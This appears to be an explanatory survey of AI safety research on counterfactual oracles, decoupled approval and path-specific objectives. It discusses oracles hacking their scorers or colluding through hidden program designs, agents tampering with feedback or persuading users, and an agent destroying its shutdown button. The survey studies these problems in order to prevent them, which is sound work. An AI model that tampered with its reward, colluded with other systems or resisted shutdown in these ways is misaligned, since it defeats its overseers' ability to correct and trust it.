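The quality of the answers that people read depends on how well the system scores the erased ones, and it can score an erased answer only if the question has an outcome that a program can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer will be informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

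Users can widen the range of questions they can ask by promising what they will do after an erasure. In *Contest* (2019), Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. In one example from *Contest*, a funder wants to know which research team to support, but nobody can observe how well an unfunded team would have done with the money. The funder promises that, after an erasure, it will choose two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their work. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others.

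According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked it to predict what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult task themselves. After an erasure, people have to do the task so that the system can compare their result with the hidden answer. Otherwise, they read the oracle's prediction instead of doing the task.

This use comes closest to replacing a human rating. Users usually score each reply, but a person can't score an answer she isn't allowed to read. She can answer the same question herself. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a scheme of this kind in reply to the contest. After an erasure, a person works out her own answer, consulting the oracle on smaller questions if she likes, and a program measures how far the oracle's hidden answer is from hers. The hidden answer cannot have influenced her. But the program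 has to compare two pieces of writing, which is much harder than subtracting one share price from another, and an oracle could exploit any flaw in the comparison.

The oracle also learns slowly, because at 1% erasure only one episode in 100 teaches it anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted their network's error against the number of erased episodes, with a mark at every 500. At 1% erasure, the oracle would have to answer about 50,000 questions to get from one mark to the next. Raising the rate to 10% would reduce that to 5,000, but users would then lose one answer in ten.

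Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) described the design in terms more familiar to machine learning engineers. An erasure amounts to choosing an episode for training after the system has answered. Because the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot behave well on training questions and badly on the rest. It also never stops learning, so it can adapt when the world changes, but its answers may be very bad, even dangerous, until it does.

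### A scorer out of the oracle's reach

The derivation assumes that an erased answer affects the score only through its distance from F. Wei Dai first argued that ordinary supervised training satisfies this condition, because the scorer only measures the distance between a stored answer and a correct label that came from elsewhere. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He wrote that if the designer's plan is to make that machine very hard to hack, the oracle is still "looking for ways to hurt you".

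Paul Christiano, who had earlier proposed a similar scheme called "counterfactual oversight", answered that gradient descent would not train the oracle to hack its scorer. Gradient descent is the standard procedure that adjusts a network slightly after each example to reduce its error. An oracle that hacked the scorer and gave itself an error of zero would stop receiving adjustments. Christiano thought the danger was instead that training might happen to produce a network with goals the designer did not intend, which researchers call the problem of inner alignment.

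Wei Dai worked through the reply by comparing a network that tries to minimize the true distance between its answer and the label with one that tries to minimize the number the scorer records. The two behave identically whenever neither has a chance to hack the scorer, so the designer cannot tell them apart by their performance in training. Even the first network might gain by changing the label to match its answer. Wei Dai concluded that the designer needs a network that acts as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. He doubted that training would easily produce one, and he added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind.

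The scorer is harder to protect when an answer takes longer to score. Wei Dai also worried that an oracle might foresee a hostile government or another AI system taking control of its reward, and might start giving answers that serve that future controller. If the question is about next year's profits, the takeover could happen at any time in the year before the answer is scored. In a discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant asked how anyone could secure a scorer against a superintelligence, and preferred an oracle with no wish to escape.

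Armstrong and O'Rourke openly assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the scorer, but this fits awkwardly with their worst case, an oracle that could persuade any human reader. The design makes more sense for a system that is good at influencing people but poor at breaking into computers, because it removes people from the scored episodes and leaves only a simple program to protect.

### Asking again after an erasure

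Armstrong and O'Rourke warn the investor against asking a second oracle when an erasure leaves him without a forecast. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two oracles' erasure events. The first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), the value to expect when nobody reads its forecast. If the oracle can predict that the investor will then read the second oracle's forecast, its answer will include the effects of that reading. The investor needs E(F | E₁, E₂), the value to expect when he reads neither forecast.

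The formula from the company experiment shows how much this matters. Take the company with an unread profit of 6, and suppose the investor keeps asking new oracles until one answer escapes erasure. Let o be the answer that each oracle gives, and ε the probability of erasure. When one oracle's answer disappears, the next one gets through with probability 1 − ε, and the profit is then 4.2 + 0.6o. Otherwise the next answer disappears too, and the investor is back in the same position, with an expected profit of o. Each oracle's answer must therefore satisfy

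o = (1 − ε)(4.2 + 0.6o) + ε·o.

The solution is o = 10.5, whatever the value of ε. Repeated asking has brought back the self-fulfilling forecast.

To avoid this, the investor must do without a forecast until the outcome is known. That is a small sacrifice for one careful user, but he cannot make others do the same. If two rival firms ask separate oracles about the same company, and each erases 1% of answers independently, both answers are erased only about once in 10,000 questions. Each oracle therefore learns almost entirely from episodes in which people have read the other's forecast. The firms could solve this by using the same random draw to decide when to erase answers, but they would have to agree to this and trust each other to stay silent after an erasure.

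### Oracles that reward each other

Several oracles might also cooperate against the people using them. Armstrong and O'Rourke saw this risk in their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answers, but it can choose them only from a short list that the designer considers safe. Suppose five-bit messages are safe and a user needs ten bits of information, so he gets five from each of two oracles. If he cannot check the first half before the second arrives, the oracles may be able to assemble a dangerous ten-bit message that neither could have sent alone.

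Counterfactual oracles can earn something when people read each other's answers, although they seem safer because none of them earns anything in an episode in which people read its own answer. Suppose that oracles A and B each have a 1% chance of erasure and that scores run from 0 to 1. Each hides in its answer the design of a program that will arrange a perfect score for the other oracle if people build it. When A's answer is erased, people read B's answer 99% of the time, and A then scores 1. In the remaining 1%, both answers are erased and A may score 0. A's expected score after an erasure is therefore at least 0.99. If the question is hard and an honest answer would average only 0.9, both oracles gain by cooperating.

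Whether A and B would do this depends on how they reason. The design that A hides in its answer never helps A, because people see it only when A earns nothing. So A has no reason to include it if A treats B's answer as fixed, but may have one if it expects B, as a similar system, to make the same choice. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes causal oracles, which consider only what their predictions cause and treat everything else as fixed, from acausal ones.

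Causal reasoning is not a complete defence. B's program might give A a perfect score only if A's erased answer also contained a hidden design. If A can foresee this, even purely causal reasoning will lead it to include the design, because that answer scores highest.

One possible repair is to make A plan in two stages. A first works out how the world would look if it, and every system that copies or predicts it, gave a blank answer, and then chooses the best answer for that world. B has nothing to gain from helping an oracle that returns a blank, so in the imagined world B makes no offer and A answers honestly. But A will sometimes be wrong about how other systems respond to it, and the repair protects only oracles whose designers adopt it.

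In the replies to Stuart Armstrong's contest, Wei Dai asked whether Hubinger's scheme had a related problem, in which a single oracle might answer the smaller questions in a way that made the person's final answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that this could not happen if the oracle optimized only its score on the current question. If it optimized for more than that, he added, it could use its first answer to make the second question easier even without smaller questions.

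Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when all the smaller answers were erased along with the main one. With four smaller questions and a 1% chance of erasure for each answer, all five would be erased once in ten billion attempts. Wei Dai pointed out that people would then have to do all the work by hand, which would be impossible for a large problem.

Christiano doubted that such arguments about incentives, which predict that a model will have some property because it would help the model earn reward, could settle much. He wanted an argument that training would actually find a model with that property. Hubinger was pessimistic about this, and expected most trained systems with goals of their own to care about more than the erased episodes. Neither had experimental evidence. If Hubinger is right, a correct reward formula is not enough to make a counterfactual oracle safe, because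 the trained system may pursue something else.

### Rewarding actions by a judgment the agent did not shape

An assistant that books flights or edits files cannot hide its actions from the world. Stuart Armstrong extended the idea to such agents by separating what an action achieves from what it does to some variable that the agent should leave alone. That variable might be the reward function that a user will eventually teach the agent. The designer picks a harmless default action, â, and the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

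Σ P(β | â) · E[S | β, a], summed over the possible values β of the protected variable.

An ordinary agent would use P(β | a) instead of P(β | â), so it could gain by making a convenient β more likely.

In an invented example, an assistant writes reports for a user who has not yet decided whether she wants them thorough or quick. If the assistant does nothing to sway her, there is an 80% chance she will prefer thorough reports. The assistant could lower that chance to 10% by trying to talk her into wanting quick ones.

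| Action | Score if she prefers thorough | Score if she prefers quick | Ordinary expected score | Score with default probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a thorough report | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Persuade her, then write a quick one | 2 | 12 | 11.0 | 4.0 |

The ordinary agent persuades her, because it expects 11 points for doing so. With the default probabilities, persuasion adds nothing to the score of a quick report, so the agent writes a thorough one.

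Everitt and colleagues extend this method to agents that act over many steps. They replace the default action with a fixed safe policy, which the designer chooses because it should have little influence on the user. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have given it had it followed that policy, and then optimizes that function. This counterfactual reward can include corrections that the user has yet to make, whereas evaluation by current preferences cannot.

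In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that she would have told it to collect diamonds. It can start collecting them without waiting for her correction.

Everitt and colleagues call this kind of learning "uninfluenceable", a term they take from a 2020 paper by Armstrong and co-authors. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot change its expected result. In the reports example, the agent may find out which kind the user would have preferred, but it cannot change the 80% chance that she would have preferred thorough ones.

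### More information and ignored corrections

The agent still has a reason to find out what the user would have wanted. If the assistant knew in advance which reports she would have preferred, it could always write that kind, and its expected score would rise by 1.6 points, from 8.8 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4. This is usually welcome, because it gives the assistant a reason to ask her. But Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might also interrogate its user by force. The reward blocks attempts to change the answer but doesn't limit how the agent obtains it.

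They prove that, under the same three assumptions as for evaluation by current preferences, the agent's only possible incentive regarding the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This is weaker than their result for TI-ignoring agents, which rules out every such incentive.

With this method, the agent needs only to predict what the user would have done, which it can learn from experience. The designer does not have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what she really wants, as direct learning requires. But the user must respond to events in the same way in the real world and the imagined one, and the agent must have seen enough of her responses to predict them. Oracles get direct evidence of what she would have done from erased episodes, while an acting agent gets it only if it sometimes follows the safe policy or something close to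 it.

The agent may also ignore corrections that it ought to accept. Suppose the assistant's first thorough report shows the user that she doesn't need so much detail, so she asks for quick reports from then on. But if the safe policy would never have produced that report, she would not have made the request under that policy, and the agent may keep writing thorough reports. Everitt and colleagues list this among the method's drawbacks, along with the amount of computation needed to work out what would have happened. Their suggested safeguard for direct learning, letting the user replace the learning process, also applies here.

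### Erasure inside the planning model

The original oracle has to throw away real answers to create episodes that nobody has influenced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a way to simulate those episodes instead. Holtman's systems learn a model of the real world and then build a second, deliberately different model, which he calls the planning world. They work out the best action in the planning world and carry it out in the real one.

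He introduces the method with a game in which a player adds the numbers on two dice. In the planning world, one die has a six on every face. A program that forecasts the average total there will output 9.5, although it has learned that the real average is 7. The error comes from how the designer built the planning world, so better data about the real dice would not remove it.

Holtman uses the method to design emergency stop buttons, an input terminal through which people can correct an agent's reward function, and a counterfactual oracle. The oracle's planning world can be one where nobody reads the answer. The system finds the answer that would score best there and gives it to a real reader. Answers are erased only in the model, so users still get every answer, and the system can learn from what happens after people read them.

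But the oracle then has to work out what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. Suppose that in the company experiment it forecasts a profit of 6 and the actual profit is 7.8. If it uses the correct formula, 0.7x + 0.6o, where x is the profit if nobody had read the forecast and o is the forecast, it can calculate that x is 6. If it mistakenly gives the forecast a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.6, it will calculate that x is about 6.9. A single outcome cannot reveal the mistake, since both formulas fit a profit of 7.8. The oracle could find it by giving a range of answers and comparing the results, or by occasionally hiding a real answer and seeing what the company earns.

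## Separating the action judged from the action taken, 2014 to 2020

Decoupled approval does not require hiding the agent's answers, so it also suits agents whose actions people can see. The agent chooses two actions independently, carries out one, and learns only from a person's judgment of the other. If it flatters her while she judges the other action, her better mood does not reinforce the flattery.

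Uesato and colleagues worked out the design in the 2020 paper that also tested the tampering detector. They combined a proposal for agents that learn from ratings of actions with a result about how agents can learn from false rewards.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed learning from ratings of actions in the essay now known as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. His agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, it does not plan towards consequences. If a task needs foresight, the overseer has to supply it through the ratings.

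The overseer's judgment limits what the agent can achieve. A chess program of this kind plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano accepted that the quality of the agent's decisions is limited by whichever is less able, the agent or the overseer. He hoped to raise the limit by having the agent predict what the overseer would say if given hours to think, many assistants and powerful computers. He also expected these agents to have milder failures. An apathetic overseer would get an agent that makes little effort, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal may work hard for the wrong thing and hide that it is doing so.

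The overseer's ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake is, as well as which action is best. Suppose an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rated a fatal crossing −1,000, the expected rating would fall to about −9 and the agent would stay off the bridge.

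In one version, the agent learns from examples, and the overseer may rate any action at any time, including actions the agent never took. Christiano claimed that this agent would "make no effort to manipulate these judgments". One reason to believe him is that if an action makes the overseer more generous about everything, it also raises the ratings of its alternatives. But he conceded that the agent's predictions depend on what it expects to do, since its actions affect what the overseer says later. He did not prove the claim, and it can fail because of this dependence.

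### Evidence from another place

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn when some of the rewards it observes are false. They first proved an impossibility result. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows nothing about how false ones arise, every world it might be in has a counterpart where each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the agent observes the same numbers. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

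So in the worst case, any agent falls short of the best possible policy by at least half as much as the worst agent does. One example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower, where the water short-circuits its sensor. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this harder, because the agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it. If the reward it observes there is falsely high, it gets no other evidence that could correct the error. With decoupled feedback, the agent in one situation receives information about the reward of another, randomly chosen situation. Learning from stories works this way, since a story can describe a situation the agent is not in.

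Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two situations, A and B. Each has a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them produces false reports.

| Kind of feedback | Reports received in A | Reports received in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A is 0 | B is 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A is 0, B is 1 | A is 0, B is 1 | (0, 1) only |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that both situations were giving false reports, which the assumption rules out. More generally, suppose at most q situations can give false reports. The agent can learn every true reward if it gets reports about each situation either from a situation known to give true reports or from more than 2q different situations. When it relies on more than 2q situations, it accepts the reward that the majority report.

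The assumption that at most q situations produce false reports suits a faulty sensor better than it suits a person. A sensor that fails in the shower works again in the kitchen, but a person whose standards have changed may soon give false reports everywhere. Uesato and colleagues therefore let every situation distort the feedback by any amount, but require the distortion in a given situation to be the same whichever action the agent asks about. Like Christiano's agent, theirs asks about its present situation instead of random ones, which concentrates the person's effort on situations that the agent meets.

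### Two draws from one policy

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters directly to make well-rated actions more likely. Here, π(k|s) is the probability of action k in state s, θ denotes the parameters, and δ(s, k) is the person's undistorted approval of k in s. One round of decoupled approval works as follows.

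1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
3. It draws a query action k from the same policy, independently of a, and asks the person about k.
4. The world moves to a new state s′, in which the agent's action may have altered the person or the record of her reply. The agent receives her approval of k, possibly distorted. Call this number d.
5. It changes its parameters by α · d · ∇log π(k|s), where α is a small step size.

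The last factor, ∇log π(k|s), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make k more likely. If the agent always asked about the action it had just taken, so that k = a, this would be the standard algorithm with approval as its reward; the only change is that the agent draws k separately.

The person's approval must already account for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent maximizes only the approval of its current step. The discount factor, which sets the weight of future rewards, is therefore zero. The researchers compare the design with an impractical alternative in which the agent describes each action and waits for a rating before acting, so the action cannot influence its own rating. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without making the agent wait.

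Query-independent corruption means that the agent observes

d = δ(s, k) + c,

where c depends on the new state s′ but not on k. Pressing a button that adds 5 to every score would be an example. The expected update, leaving out the constant α, is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)].

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, and the agent drew k independently of that action. The second factor of the product is zero:

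E[∇log π(k|s)] = Σ π(k|s) · ∇π(k|s)/π(k|s) = ∇Σ π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0.

The sums run over all the actions k. Probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters cannot alter their total, and only the update for undistorted approval remains. If k = a, however, c depends on the action being judged, so the product no longer splits and the extra term favours actions that raise c.

To illustrate the cancellation with numbers, suppose the assistant from the earlier example chooses only between Plain, which deserves a rating of 6, and Persuade, which deserves 3 but adds 5 to the user's next rating. It currently picks each half the time. Its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of persuading. Each update adds half the feedback to that parameter if the query was Persuade and subtracts half the feedback if the query was Plain.

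| Action taken | Action judged | Feedback | Push towards persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 6 | −3 |
| Plain | Persuade | 3 | +1.5 |
| Persuade | Plain | 11 | −5.5 |
| Persuade | Persuade | 8 | +4 |

The four rows are equally likely and average −0.75, the same as they would without any distortion, so training makes persuasion rarer. If the agent gets feedback only on the action it has just taken, only the top and bottom rows can occur. Their average is +0.5, so the agent learns to persuade. With decoupling, individual updates still vary more than they would with honest feedback, so tampering adds noise to the training but no longer biases it.

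For this argument to hold, the evaluator only has to rate the query action on its merits, and does not have to notice tampering. The agent still has no reason to avoid tampering, and will do it by accident or if the evaluator approves of it. The proof shows that each update points the right way on average, but for a neural network with many parameters it does not guarantee that a long series of updates will reach the best policy.

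### A hidden correlation in Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They used a toy problem with two actions to show that drawing the query independently is not enough for Q-learning. The desired action deserves an approval of 1, while the corrupting action deserves 0 but adds 10 to any feedback given.

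Suppose the agent currently prefers the corrupting action. It mostly takes that action and mostly asks about it, so its estimate for that action settles near 10. Occasionally it asks about the desired action and gets 11, so its estimate for the desired action slowly climbs. Once this estimate is the higher of the two, the agent switches to the desired action and the feedback is no longer inflated. The agent now asks mostly about the desired action, gets 1 each time, and quickly lowers its estimate. Its estimate for the corrupting action is still near 10, because it has hardly asked about that action since the switch, so it goes back to corrupting the feedback.

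The two draws are independent at any given moment but correlated over the whole of training, because both come from a policy that keeps changing. Queries about the corrupting action therefore tend to come when feedback is inflated. A causal diagram of a single step would not show this, since the query has no effect on the distortion.

The remedy, called an importance-sampling correction, divides the size of each update by the probability that the agent asks about that action. An action that the agent asks about 5% of the time gets updates twenty times as large, so how often the agent asks about an action no longer affects its expected update. Policy gradients need no separate correction, because they use ∇log π, which equals ∇π/π and so already divides by the probability. If the corruption does not depend on which action the agent asks about, the corrected updates make the gap between the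 values of any two actions converge to the gap in true approval, so the actions end up in the right order even if the values themselves are wrong.

The researchers ran each version of the toy problem 100 times from random starting values and counted the runs in which the agent's estimates favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time. This happened in 98% of runs with the correction, in 15% without it, and in none for the version limited to questions about the action taken. Some of the runs without the correction succeeded because the agent started with a low estimate for the corrupting action and so rarely tried it.

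### Apples and movable blocks

The main experiment used a task called Unlock Door, set in the same REALab room where the tampering detector failed. Small apples worth 1 point each lie around the room. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a locked door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

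The distance between two blocks, a base block and an offset block, encodes the feedback, and together the blocks form a register. If the agent moves the offset block, the reading is wrong until the program next writes to the register. Moving the base block has a lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

No person took part in the experiment. The researchers first trained an agent whose rewards bypassed the blocks, then used its neural network as the evaluator. The feedback was the network's estimate of the query action's long-term value minus the average over all actions. This evaluator was accurate, was not subject to fatigue, and did not take tampering into account.

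An episode counted as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10.0 from the number the program had written. Each result averages two training runs, and each agent was tested on 5,000 episodes. The "coupled" agents in the table also learn from approval, but only approval of the action they have just taken.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
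| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental knocks. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from a failure to keep the register intact, and they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more than an agent with no motive to do so, while the decoupled Q-learning agent tampered twice as often. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well with a neural network than with a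 table of values, but they leave other explanations open.

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Coupled agents maximize the approval of one step at a time, and this short-sightedness, together with the richer feedback, cut tampering from 78% to 18% for policy gradients and 26% for Q-learning. Decoupling cut it by another 12 and 14 points, respectively. Except for the standard agents, tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between runs, so these further reductions are probably real, although there were only two runs. The return rose by 2.4 points for Q-learning, which is more than the variation between runs, and by 0.3 points for policy gradients, which is within it.

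A short-sighted agent has no reason to cross a room to reach the register. The coupled agent gathered apples as intended until its path took it next to a block, then threw the block to get high feedback and returned to the apples. *MONA* (2025) later also relied on an overseer's approval for foresight, and co-author David Lindner told the podcast AXRP (2025) that within a single step the agent can still have an incentive to seek high approval.

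How much decoupling helps therefore depends on how close the opportunities to tamper are. In another REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval-based agent, coupled or not, tampered in only 1% to 3%. The researchers had trained the evaluator in this task to disapprove of tampering, which makes the comparison less informative. They also generated 1,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions, where the distortions were larger than the rewards and a single action could cause one. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached 80% of the evaluator's own return in every environment, while the coupled agent reached that level in only 35% of them, although both were equally short-sighted.

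An assistant's situation is closer to the random environments. The researchers expect real agents to choose among large actions, such as handing an instruction to another program that works on its own for a while. One such action could start a long course of tampering, and looking only one step ahead would not prevent it.

The kind of feedback also matters. The researchers trained two other agents to imitate a demonstrator, using the blocks to transmit the demonstrator's chosen action as a number. Displacing the base block changes each number so that it refers to a different action. One of these agents earned about half the return it had earned with secure feedback, and the other earned about a quarter. With approval scores, the same displacement adds a constant to every score, which doesn't change their order.

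### Persuasion that favours itself

Real persuasion may raise some ratings more than others. For example, an agent may convince its user that persuasive assistants are the best kind, which raises only her approval of persuasion. Uesato and colleagues call such an action self-aggrandizing and concede that it violates their assumption.

Suppose that persuading adds 5 points, but only to the user's approval of persuading. Plain then scores 6 whatever the agent has just done. A query about Persuade scores 3, plus 5 if the agent has in fact just persuaded her. If p is the probability that the policy persuades, the expected score is

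3 + 5p.

At p = 0.1 persuasion scores 3.5, well below 6, and training makes it rarer. The two scores are equal at p = 0.6. At p = 0.9 persuasion scores 7.5, and training makes it more common. The outcome therefore depends on the policy's initial value of p. A new policy that has rarely tried persuasion will tend to drop it, but one that learned to persuade from earlier training on ordinary ratings may start above 0.6 and persuade even more often. Coupled approval compares 8 with 6 at every value of p, so in this example it always makes persuasion more common.

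The threshold is the gap in true approval divided by the size of the boost, here 3/5. A boost of less than 3 could never be enough to change which action is favored, but a boost of 30 lowers the threshold to p = 0.1. The researchers consider it a strength that their design should keep working as agents grow more capable, since it does not rely on the evaluator to spot tampering. The proof supports this claim for uniform distortions, but when distortions are self-aggrandizing, a more persuasive agent needs to persuade less often before training begins to reinforce the tampering.

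Lasting effects also lower the threshold. Suppose each act of persuasion affects the user's next ten ratings, including the one she gives at that step, and repeated persuasion does not add up. The boost then applies whenever at least one of the last ten actions was Persuade. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 0.6 when p is only about 0.09. A uniform shift would still cancel, however long it lasted.

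Uesato and colleagues suspect a weaker form of their guarantee could hold if the agent rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions, but they leave the proof to future work. They think this weaker guarantee may explain the good results in REALab, where their assumption is not strictly met.

The problem is more direct for an assistant that works through text, because the user normally has to read a reply to judge it, even if the assistant never sent it. If reading the reply is enough to persuade her, it will influence her as a query just as it would have as an action, and Persuade will score 8 at any value of p. The proof assumes that asking about an action is harmless, as it is for pushing a block. A designer could show the query to a different person or give the user a neutral description of it, though someone would have to write that description and she would have to trust it.

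### Foresight at second hand

Decoupled approval is harder for people to give than a rating after the fact. A user rating a completed booking can look at the ticket, but if the query is a booking the assistant never made, she has to imagine what would have followed, a difficulty Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Because the agent does not look ahead, the user must also judge each step by what it will eventually lead to. If she undervalues a dull first step in a good plan, the agent will learn to skip it.

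The theory assumes that her approval is accurate. The simulated evaluator met this assumption by construction, because its estimates came from an agent that had already mastered the task with secure rewards. Designers of real assistants have no such agent. The results therefore show that an agent can learn from good judgments without corrupting them, but not that people can supply such judgments.

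The size of the actions makes this harder to arrange. A person can hardly rate a single motor command in a robot's arm, but she can say whether the robot should go to the kitchen. The researchers expect larger actions to make approval easier to give. But a larger action also gives the agent more room to tamper before anyone judges its next choice, and the person judging has more consequences to foresee.

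Another drawback is the number of judgments. The approval-based agents trained for about 100 million steps and received feedback at each one. A person giving one judgment every five seconds, day and night, would need almost 16 years. However, the researchers did not try to reduce the amount of feedback, and they cite earlier approval-based agents that learned the Atari game Bowling, or simple levels in Minecraft, from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

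Uesato and colleagues point to two other lines of research, amplification and debate, for helping people judge plans they could not assess alone. In amplification, the overseer consults copies of the agent before giving a rating. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides so that a person can decide between them more easily. Either method would make the agent's own words part of the judging process again.

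## Counting only effects that do not pass through the person, 2016 to 2022

Decoupled approval needs a person's judgment at every training step, and it can fail when persuasion raises her approval of persuasion in particular. With a path-specific objective, the designer instead draws a causal diagram, marks the routes along which the agent may earn reward, and scores each action only by its effects along those routes.

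### Ignoring one channel

Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) formalized an idea from Chris Olah. An agent takes an action A, which may affect both B and C. The designer cares about C and wants the agent to ignore any effect that A has on C through B. For example, C might be the agent's reward and B the source code of the program that computes it. An agent that ignores its effect through B has no reason to rewrite the code.

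Taylor's rule imagines two separate actions. One action, A, determines B. The other, A′, determines everything else, with B held at the value that A gave it. Let d be the probability distribution from which the agent normally picks its actions, and d′ any alternative it might consider. The alternative scores

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)],

where A comes from d, A′ comes from d′, B follows from A, and C follows from A′ and B. U is the value of the outcome C. The agent's distribution d is optimal if no alternative d′ scores higher against it than d does itself. Because B always comes from the agent's existing habits, no alternative can score better by changing B.

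Taylor applied the rule to an agent with a shutdown button, which a human presses if the agent makes ten paperclips. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, unless the human presses the button. In that case, the agent gets the most utility if it has shut down.

| Action | Does anyone press the button? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
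| Shut down immediately | No | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button. Taylor's agent instead treats the probability of a press, p, as fixed, so shutting down scores 10p and making ten paperclips scores 10(1 − p). The other two actions always score less than the better of these two. If p were above ½, the agent would always shut down, but then nobody would press the button and p would be 0. If p were below ½, it would always make ten paperclips, and p would be 1. The only consistent solution is p = ½, where the agent chooses at random between shutting down and making ten paperclips.

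The agent now leaves the button alone, but it calculates a utility of 5 when both of the actions it chooses between have an actual utility of 0. Taylor also tried a ten-step version and looked for a rule that would stop the agent from making paperclips after someone pressed the button. None of the candidate rules was reflectively stable, because an agent following any of them would have a reason to replace it.

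A reply, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggested choosing in advance the distribution that determines B, so that the agent has only one distribution to optimize. This removes the need for a consistent solution, but commenters found other problems. If the chosen distribution consists of random actions that never lead anyone to press the button, the agent will be certain that nobody will press it and will make no effort to check whether anybody has.

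Another commenter described an agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. The note's formula rates the outcome given that nobody pressed the button. In that case the ticket must have won, so buying a ticket gets a high rating however long the odds are. Taylor's formula avoids this mistake because it sets the button to "not pressed" directly instead of treating its state as evidence about the lottery.

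A comment on Taylor's post described an agent that sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody will press a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 if it isn't. An agent that used the coin to predict the button press would average 2.5. Taylor's agent assumes the probability of a press is ½ whatever it has seen, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. One commenter thought this was correct, since the coin matters only through the button. But the problem is more serious for an agent that serves people. If B is a user's future preferences, the coin stands for everything the agent learns about what she will want, and an assistant that ignored all of it would be of little use to her.

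### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a general method in 2022. They divide the world into a robust state S, which the agent may influence freely, and a delicate state Z. A part of the world is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

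A reward can be hard to write or use for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the political views a user might hold, or designers may not trust themselves to write one. A penalty for altering the reward function is easy to write but hard to enforce, because the altered function may no longer include the penalty. Rewarding a particular market price might be illegal. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when a judge applies the law without regard to political consequences.

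Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function is not enough, because the agent can still get more reward by influencing that state. For example, the system that recommends posts for clicks could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions.

For the method to be safe, the delicate state must also be stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a hammer. They also draw on a distinction from computer security, where making people type a project's name before deleting it from a website protects against accidents but not against intruders. The path-specific objective suits parts of the world protected in this way, because it removes the agent's reason to tamper with them deliberately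 but does not prevent accidental harm.

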